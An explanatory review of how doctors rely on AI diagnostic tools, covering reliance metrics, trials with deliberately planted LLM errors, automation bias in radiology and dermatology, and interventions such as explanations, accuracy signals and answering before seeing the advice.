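A doctor relies on a tool if she would have decided differently, or kept checking, had its output been different or missing. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a lung, decides it is probably a tumour, and then displays the AI program's mark, which is in the same place. If she would have written the same report without the mark, she hasn't relied on it. If she was unsure and stopped looking once the mark appeared, it settled her decision, even though her answer never changed. An observer usually can't tell which of these happened, and she may not know herself.

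Suppose a sepsis alert appears for a patient who looks well. The doctor doubts it and gives no antibiotics, but she orders a blood test she would not otherwise have ordered. She has relied on the alert in deciding whether to test but not whether to treat.

If a doctor orders a blood test because of a sepsis alert and the result is normal, whether the order was over-reliance depends on what the alert meant. In the earlier example, 2% of all patients had sepsis, compared with 14% of those flagged. An alert that means "this patient has sepsis" would therefore usually be wrong, but one that means "this patient's risk is 14%, up from 2%" may well be right, and a cheap blood test is a sensible response to it. Researchers have to decide what the alert meant before they can count how often doctors wrongly accepted it.

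Reliance is hardest to observe when the tool gives no advice. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. She would normally look up the dose, but she skips the check because the prescribing software usually warns about dosing problems and no warning has appeared. She has relied on the software by taking the missing warning as a sign that the dose is safe, but the record shows no advice that she accepted or rejected.

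Relying on the absence of a warning is riskier where the problem is common. It is also riskier if the software doesn't check for that problem, because a doctor who assumes it does is relying on a check that never took place.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments measure only whether a person's answer changes after seeing the tool's answer. The crudest measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of final decisions that match the tool's, including those that would have matched without its influence. A better measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which people switched to the tool's answer.

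Many clinical tools give a risk score, where a doctor can move part of the way. For these, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the tool's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees the AI tool's score of 60%, and revises the estimate to 30%. The doctor has moved a quarter of the way toward the tool's score, so the weight given to that score is 0.25.

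None of these measures takes account of whether the tool was right. A doctor who switches every time has a switch fraction of 100% and will follow the tool into all its mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates that do take account of it. A person answers alone, sees the tool's advice and then answers again. The rates are:

relative AI reliance = cases where the doctor was wrong, the tool was right and the doctor switched ÷ all cases where the doctor was wrong and the tool was right

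relative self-reliance = cases where the doctor was right, the tool was wrong and the doctor held firm ÷ all cases where the doctor was right and the tool was wrong

A doctor who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a doctor who ignores all of it scores the reverse. A doctor who could always tell whose answer was better would score 100% on both.

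Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 online participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a tool that was right on half of them. Half the participants saw only the tool's advice. They took correct advice in 30% of the cases where they needed it and resisted wrong advice in 72% of the cases where they should have. The other half also saw which words had most influenced the tool, and their figures were 39% and 69%. The explanations seem to have helped people accept correct advice, while the small drop in resistance could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, people who trusted the tool more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

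The rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the tool's, because nobody can tell whether the tool had any influence. Older methods often count these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer's approach, and another ten used one that counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. The choice of approach can change a result a great deal, as the largest medical example shows.

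### Forty-six physicians and 736 decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied the two rates to doctors using an LLM. The study's tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model hospitals can host on their own computers.

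The researchers recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had worked for at least ten years since finishing their training. Each physician took 16 multiple-choice questions, answering each one alone at first. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The researchers did not tell them whether CORA was right.

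Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed level and one got worse. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

Doctors took correct advice they needed in 110 of 171 cases, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They resisted wrong advice that could have misled them in 31 of 48 cases, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. These 219 decisions were 30% of the total. The older approach would also count the 44 cases where both the doctor and the AI were wrong as over-reliance, which would raise the apparent rate of following wrong advice from 35% to 66%.

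The rates also explain most of the improvement. Doctors gained 110 right answers by taking correct advice and lost 17 (48 − 31) when the advice was wrong, which gives (110 − 17) ÷ 736, or 12.6 percentage points. The observed rise was 11.8 points. The difference comes from six questions on which the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had also given the right answer. These changes may be slips or second thoughts, but they are hardly reliance, since the doctor moved away from the tool's answer. Subtracting them gives (110 − 17 − 6) ÷ 736, or 11.8 points.

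If doctors never change an answer that the tool shares, the general formula is:

net gain = [relative AI reliance × (cases with doctor wrong, tool right) − (1 − relative self-reliance) × (cases with doctor right, tool wrong)] ÷ all cases

CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person and a tool together can beat the tool alone only if the person resists wrong advice more often than they refuse correct advice. Here doctors resisted wrong advice 31 times and refused correct advice 61 times. Chanda and colleagues place their doctors in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" of a chart of the two rates. But the doctors fail Schemmer's stricter test for a whole set of cases, which requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the tool alone.

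The doctors lost more right answers to under-reliance (61) than to false reliance (17), though the paper's title stresses false reliance. The 17 are arguably more worrying, because a doctor who gives up a right answer leaves the patient worse off than without the tool, while one who refuses correct advice does not. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite work in which refusing correct advice was also the more common failure. The section on ignored alerts covers refusals in live care.

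### The same doctors with a different tool

The net gain depends on the mix of cases as well as on the doctors. Suppose doctors with the same two rates use another tool on 100 patients. In 10 cases the doctor is wrong and the tool is right, and in 20 the reverse is true. The doctors gain 0.643 × 10, or 6.4, right answers and lose 0.354 × 20, or 7.1, for a net loss of about 0.7 right answers per 100 patients.

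If doctor and tool are both right in another 60 cases and both wrong in the last 10, the doctor alone gets 80 right, the tool alone gets 70, and the doctor with the tool gets a little over 79. A skilled specialist using a general tool might be in roughly this position. At these rates, the tool makes the doctor less accurate overall once there are more than about 1.8 cases in which it could mislead her for every case in which it could correct her. In Chanda's study, cases in which CORA could correct the doctor were more common, with 171 of them against 48 in which it could mislead her.

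Better models shift that balance further in the tool's favour. GPT-5, with the same search system, answered 93.0% of a larger set of these questions correctly, and newer models have come out since. Doctors who use better models should get wrong advice less often, though they may also get less practice at catching it.

The calculation assumes that the doctors' two rates stay the same when the tool changes, which is doubtful. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person used two tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other trained mostly on dengue, which made it diagnose dengue too often. The researchers picked cases so that both tools were right exactly half the time.

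| Tool | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal numbers | 55% | 58% |
| Trained mostly on dengue | 12% | 75% |

With the skewed tool, participants almost stopped taking correct advice. This was probably sensible in part, because the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, and a participant who took that seriously would reject many dengue diagnoses that the study scored as correct. Even so, the two tools produced very different behaviour despite having the same accuracy. A hospital can't assume that its own staff, using its own software, will match the rates from one trial.

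### Sources that seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues also split the rates by whether the doctor thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Took correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

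Doctors were much more willing to follow CORA's advice when a source seemed to support it, even when the advice was wrong. In 15 of the 17 cases where doctors abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, they had rated the accompanying source as supportive. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

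The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. By following advice that appeared supported, the doctors gained 93 right answers and lost 15. They may have been too strict with unsupported advice. When they and CORA disagreed in those cases, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times, yet the doctors took only a third of the correct advice.

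The figures for resistance rest on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values given the small sample, is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% and 79% to 100% for the 92%. These ranges are far apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, which is a bigger weakness than the small sample. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. If so, the ratings were a result of belief in the answer and are weak evidence of how sources affect it.

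*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) provides some support for a causal effect. It compared groups who saw different kinds of explanation. People who saw explanations with examples followed correct advice more often than people who saw explanations that only pointed to important features of the case. They also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. This is the same pattern as with citations, although examples are not citations. Chanda and colleagues propose settling the question for doctors with experiments that pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only match their topic. The next section covers trials that deliberately include wrong advice, which also means researchers don't have to wait for a good tool to make enough mistakes.

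### Answering before seeing the advice

To measure either rate, researchers must ask for an answer before showing the tool's advice, which changes the task. A doctor who has committed herself to a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it, and she has also thought about the case more than she might have if she had started with the tool's answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may have led their participants to take less advice. In clinics, doctors often see the tool's answer first, as when a radiologist opens a scan on which a program has already marked a shadow. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore make over-reliance look rarer than it is in such settings.

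Researchers can instead show the advice from the start and record whether the doctor follows it. This is closer to practice, but they no longer know what each doctor would have decided alone. They can estimate the tool's average effect on accuracy by comparing doctors who have it with similar doctors who don't, but they can't identify which individual decisions it improved or made worse.

Asking doctors to answer twice also gives them a second look at the question, which might improve accuracy without any tool. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered without the tool. But in the 44 cases where the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no doctor reached the right answer on the second attempt. This suggests that a second look alone did little, although those questions were probably harder than average and the wrong advice can't have helped.

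### Scoring every answer as right or wrong

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it can lead to contradictory conclusions about whether people rely on a tool too much or too little. Doctors with CORA did worse than CORA alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, but they also gave up right answers, which suggests that they followed it too much.

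Guo and colleagues distinguish how often a person sides with the tool in a disagreement from how well the person chooses when to do so. Chanda's figures can illustrate the difference. In the 219 disagreements where one party was right, doctors sided with CORA at most 127 times (58%) and ended up right 141 times. Siding with CORA equally often but at random would have made them right about 119 times, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Always siding with CORA would have made them right 171 times. Training these doctors to spot the tool's errors might help, but so would telling them how accurate it was.

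Guo and colleagues also argue that a right-or-wrong score doesn't reflect how close the decision was. Suppose a doctor has a 70% chance of being right about a rash and the tool has a 71% chance. If she keeps her own answer and it is wrong, the score records under-reliance, although her choice was almost as good as accepting the tool's answer. The same choice would be a serious mistake if the tool had a 95% chance of being right. The two rates also don't reflect the consequences of an error, since a missed skin cancer and a poor choice of acne cream each count as one wrong answer.

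### Repeated exposure

A doctor may behave differently after six months with a tool than in her first hour. In von Felten's experiment, people using the skewed tool chose dengue more and more often as the session went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice. That result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group. If the tool's earlier outputs have shaped a person's first answer, that answer no longer shows what the person would have decided without the tool, and the two rates don't capture all of the tool's influence.

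*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) splits a tool's total effect into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when a doctor first gets the tool's advice, and the habituation effect is the further change from repeated use. As an invented example, suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 80% when they first use a tool and 76% after six months with it. If nothing else has changed, the immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −4 and the total effect is +6. A one-day experiment would measure only the 10-point gain and miss the later decline.

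Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that advise people, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. In many trials, chance determines for each patient whether the doctor sees the tool's advice. The same doctor therefore treats both groups, and what she learns from the tool with one patient can affect how she treats a later patient without it. She also sees the advice less often than she would in routine use, so if she is slowly becoming careless about checking it, the trial will understate how careless she would become.

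To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi would assign each doctor to one of several schedules. Some doctors would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Those who stop would also show whether using the tool had changed their unaided ability (see the section on skills). However, such a trial needs many doctors, and it wastes some of them if the hospital only wants to know the total effect.

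### Exam questions in place of patients

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who may have little knowledge to judge the advice by and little to lose by accepting it. Chanda's study is much more relevant to medicine because its participants were practising physicians, but they were still answering written questions. The researchers also kept only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA's search system had rated its own results as sufficient, and doctors asking about real patients cannot limit themselves to such questions.

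The physicians also had to rate every cited passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before giving a final answer. On a busy ward, a doctor may not open the sources at all. She may also accept an answer because she recognises the name of a guideline, whereas the researchers hid those names. She can phone a colleague, examine the patient again or wait a day, none of which the study allowed. It is hard to say whether reliance on CORA would be higher or lower under those conditions.

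Reliance is easier to measure with multiple-choice questions than with patients, because the questions have an answer key. An LLM's reply about a patient may give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong. The correct diagnosis may also take weeks to emerge, or never emerge if the patient recovers, and until it does, nobody can tell whether a doctor who followed the tool relied on it too much.

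## When doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor may also accept a wrong answer after checking it carefully and finding nothing wrong with it.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

One of the two forms of automation bias is the error of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice from software. Software that reads electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who don't have it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted these false readings in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

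Doctors make an error of omission when they fail to act because an AI tool didn't prompt them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without an AI program's marks. On the cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many AI errors, but the drop is large. The readers may have assumed that a breast without marks was healthy.

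Two other problems can look the same to an observer. Doctors may be anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first answer they see, whatever its source. They may also be misinformed and reasoning soundly from a false fact.

Suppose an LLM suggests gout for a patient whose swollen knee is really infected, and the doctor treats gout. She may have anchored on the suggestion because she read it before examining the knee, in which case a colleague's note would have swayed her just as much. She may have been misinformed, if the LLM misreported a test result and she had no reason to doubt it. Or she may have noticed a fever, which pointed to infection, but disregarded it because she assumed the LLM had taken it into account. Only this last case is clearly automation bias. The infection goes untreated in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting wrong diagnoses.

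### Forty-four trained doctors and three planted errors

From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to write prompts and judge the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

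Reviewers scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group a physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

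The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect participants who never consulted it, the loss on the flawed cases among those who did was roughly 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). This suggests that the loss when a doctor read a wrong recommendation was larger than the 14-point average.

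The trial does not show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without an LLM, so the 14-point difference combines any gain from the unaltered advice with any loss from the flawed advice. If these doctors would have scored 80% alone (an invented figure), the unaltered advice raised their score by about 5 points and the flawed advice lowered it by about 7. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would need to know the size of both effects.

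### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial doesn't isolate a bias towards machines. The argument has four steps:

1. The two groups differed only in whether some of the advice was wrong. Both had advice from ChatGPT.
2. Wrong information makes doctors less accurate whether it comes from software, a colleague or a textbook.
3. The flawed set would therefore have lowered scores even among doctors with no special leaning towards machines.
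4. So the gap between the groups does not measure such a leaning.

The first step describes the design, and the last two follow if the second is true. The objection matters because the researchers had planned to interpret the gap this way. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes "greater score disparities indicating stronger automation bias".

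The trial's results could still reflect automation bias, which, as defined here, doesn't require doctors to favour machines over people. A doctor only has to favour the output over contrary evidence or her own checking, and these doctors had the training and reference sources to check. However, the scores don't show whether a doctor skipped the check or made it and still found the wrong answer convincing.

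Adding a third group of doctors would settle most of the dispute. They would get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, with a label saying that a human specialist wrote them. If this group also scored about 73%, the doctors were responding to wrong advice in general. If it scored 80%, the machine label would account for about 7 points. An LLM's fluent style may also be persuasive, but to test that, researchers would have to keep the label fixed and vary the writing.

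*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) came close to this design. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, and the study varied whether the advice was right and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. The researchers report in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that wrong advice misled physicians under either label. It misled emergency and internal-medicine doctors more than radiologists. Sánchez describes the loss of accuracy as similar under the two labels. This supports the second step of the objection, although short advice on an X-ray differs from a page of LLM reasoning, and doctors in 2021 had not yet spent years using chatbots.

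Labelling advice as AI-generated can still make doctors respond to it more or less favourably. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it more highly when they thought it came from an AI system. By contrast, in *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish general practitioners a result for a suspected urinary infection, presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test with the same accuracy. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the result was presented as an AI prediction.

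Even the sceptical Danish doctors gave the evidence too much weight in one situation. Some of them saw both the AI's result and the dipstick result, and the researchers told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They still adjusted their estimates almost as much as doctors who had two independent results, so they counted the dipstick twice. Doctors can make this mistake in combining evidence even if they don't trust machines at all.

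Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that much of the 14-point gap has little to do with machines in particular. The best remedy depends on the cause. A course on the weaknesses of chatbots might help doctors who trust software too much, but it would do less for a doctor who accepts any confident second opinion.

### Sixty patients and a false label

Doctors in Qazi's trial never found out whether their diagnoses were right. In ordinary practice they sometimes do, which might help them recognize a bad tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with two experiments on 223 self-described doctors recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

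Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant saw the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It worked moderately well in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

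| | Drug works (105 participants) | Drug is useless (118 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave it to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave it to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

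Participants followed the label when they treated patients, which helps explain why they still believed it at the end. In the first experiment, a typical participant gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, they would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who counted recoveries without allowing for how many patients had received the drug would have thought the AI was right. A real tool that influences treatment can affect the evidence in the same way, and doctors seldom learn what would have happened to a patient they left untreated.

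The participants also had some reason to persist. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates will often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. A careful doctor who initially believed the label could not have ruled out a modest real difference after 60 patients. Nobody had told the participants whether the system had passed any tests, and Vinas and colleagues think the participants probably assumed it had.

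Participants' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse because they are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, yet participants rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. But participants were mainly mistaken about the drug. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, and participants did so even for the patients whom the AI had described as poor candidates.

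Neither experiment included a group whose labels came from a human, so Zwaan's objection applies here too. Two findings strengthen it. The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without explicitly attributing the classification to AI. In the first experiment, participants who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow its labels more closely when deciding whom to treat.

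### What experience protects against

Before LLMs became common in clinics, researchers had measured how experienced and inexperienced doctors respond to wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. There was no such system, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. Each suggestion proposed a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that guides what happens next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

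| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When given a wrong suggestion, they resisted it about twice as often as the beginners but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. Their exact error rate is uncertain because the group had only five people.

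The harm in a clinic would depend on how often the tool was wrong. At the study's error rate of 30%, an inexperienced reader would choose the right category for about 62% of mammograms (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). At an error rate of 5%, the figure would be about 77%. This assumes that readers would be equally watchful at both error rates, but they might well check less if they rarely saw the tool make a mistake.

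More recent studies have found that experience gives stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was misleading, the share of junior residents' decisions about what to do next that were correct fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For cases that were cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents' results hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). All of the senior residents had completed a placement in breast imaging.

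The planted errors in that study were large, with the misleading estimates differing from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior resident who reads a description of an obvious tumour will not trust a low risk score. On a five-point scale, the seniors' typical confidence in the misleading estimates was 1, while the juniors' was 3. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories are harder to tell apart, which may be why even very experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in Dratsch's study.

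*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how an AI's false marks on brain scans affected readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, but the pattern matches the residents'.

Experience therefore seems to protect doctors best when a tool marks something they can inspect and they know what a healthy version looks like. It may help less when the tool misses something, because there is no mark to check. For example, the British readers who overlooked more cancers with AI already did this work for the health service. Seniority also helps less outside a doctor's own specialty, and many of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence are outside theirs.

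### Written explanations

A tool's stated reasons can help a doctor find the faulty step and reject a wrong conclusion, but only if wrong answers come with visibly worse reasons and the doctor knows enough to notice. The first condition often fails with LLMs because they can write a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The lay participants judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar pictures, or a written explanation from an LLM.

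| What lay users saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. They still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. People gained an average of 13.4 points on the ten cases where the AI was right and lost an average of 21.1 on the two where it was wrong. This works out to an average gain of about 7.7 points across all twelve cases, compared with 4.8 when people saw only the AI's answer. If the effects were the same for other tools, written explanations would give better results than answers alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

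That average doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. Most of the improvement across all the formats came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people worry and needless appointments. But someone who decides not to see a doctor about a melanoma because of a written explanation could die. Lay users also found poor explanations persuasive, so they were not judging whether to believe the AI by the quality of its reasons.

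The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Wrong advice in any format barely lowered the physicians' accuracy.

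Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so their results are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' claim that the physicians were resilient. The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence that knowledge helps, because they deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. Written explanations did benefit the physicians by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

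Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off among 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the net gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). Students who saw explanations also treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

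In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, listing the factors behind an AI recommendation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed it. Some participants found the listed factors medically implausible.

Explanations have mostly made people more willing to accept an AI tool's answer, much as citations did for the dermatologists in Chanda's study. This can raise average accuracy when the tool is accurate, but it does little to help people catch the tool's errors.

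### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested that AI systems could display the probability of each output so that users know when to be careful. A busy doctor could then check only the low-probability outputs, provided the probability is low mainly when the tool is wrong. If wrong answers also get high probabilities, the display will make them more convincing.

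Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

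The doctors with the signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to large. The earlier trial used a different model and a different group of doctors, so its 14-point loss can't be compared directly with this gain.

The 7.6-point difference also covers all six cases, so doctors may have rejected more of the flawed recommendations, accepted more of the sound ones, or both. The design can't separate the effect of the reminder about general accuracy from that of the traffic light either. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a good overall test score doesn't show which of the six recommendations are wrong and could even encourage a doctor to accept them all.

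The signal gave doctors real information as well as a reminder to be careful, because the three other models effectively provided a second opinion. Those models were well placed to catch the errors, since people had inserted them into ChatGPT's text and there was no reason for the other models to make the same ones. An LLM's own mistakes may be harder to detect this way. If ChatGPT and the other three models had all learned the same outdated treatment from the same articles, all three could approve it. A trial using errors that the LLM made itself would be a harder test and more useful to hospitals.

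### Answering before the tool does

Requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis first should reduce anchoring, because they examine the case before any suggestion can influence what they notice. They can also compare their diagnosis with the tool's and look again if the two differ. As noted earlier, though, people who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up when the tool is right.

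*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of showing AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw the findings together with the images, and others made their own assessment before seeing the findings. Those who saw everything at once anchored more on the AI. Both approaches took about the same time, which weakens the objection that busy clinicians don't have time to make their own assessment first.

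In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and others saw it from the start. Final accuracy was about the same for both groups, among lay people and physicians. But when the AI was wrong, those who had seen its suggestion from the start did worse. Answering first therefore seems to have protected participants from some of the AI's errors, while making them benefit less from its correct suggestions.

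The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The measure is crude, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions and would probably have got most of those cases wrong without the AI. But it suggests that the physicians' apparent resilience depended partly on thinking about the photograph before reading a fluent argument.

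Experiments with LLMs have not shown that doctors' overall accuracy depends much on whether they consult the AI before or after making their own diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors in both groups did better than those using conventional reference sources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy therefore has little reason to require either order, though the case for having doctors make their own diagnosis first is stronger if the hospital worries more about AI leading them away from a correct one.

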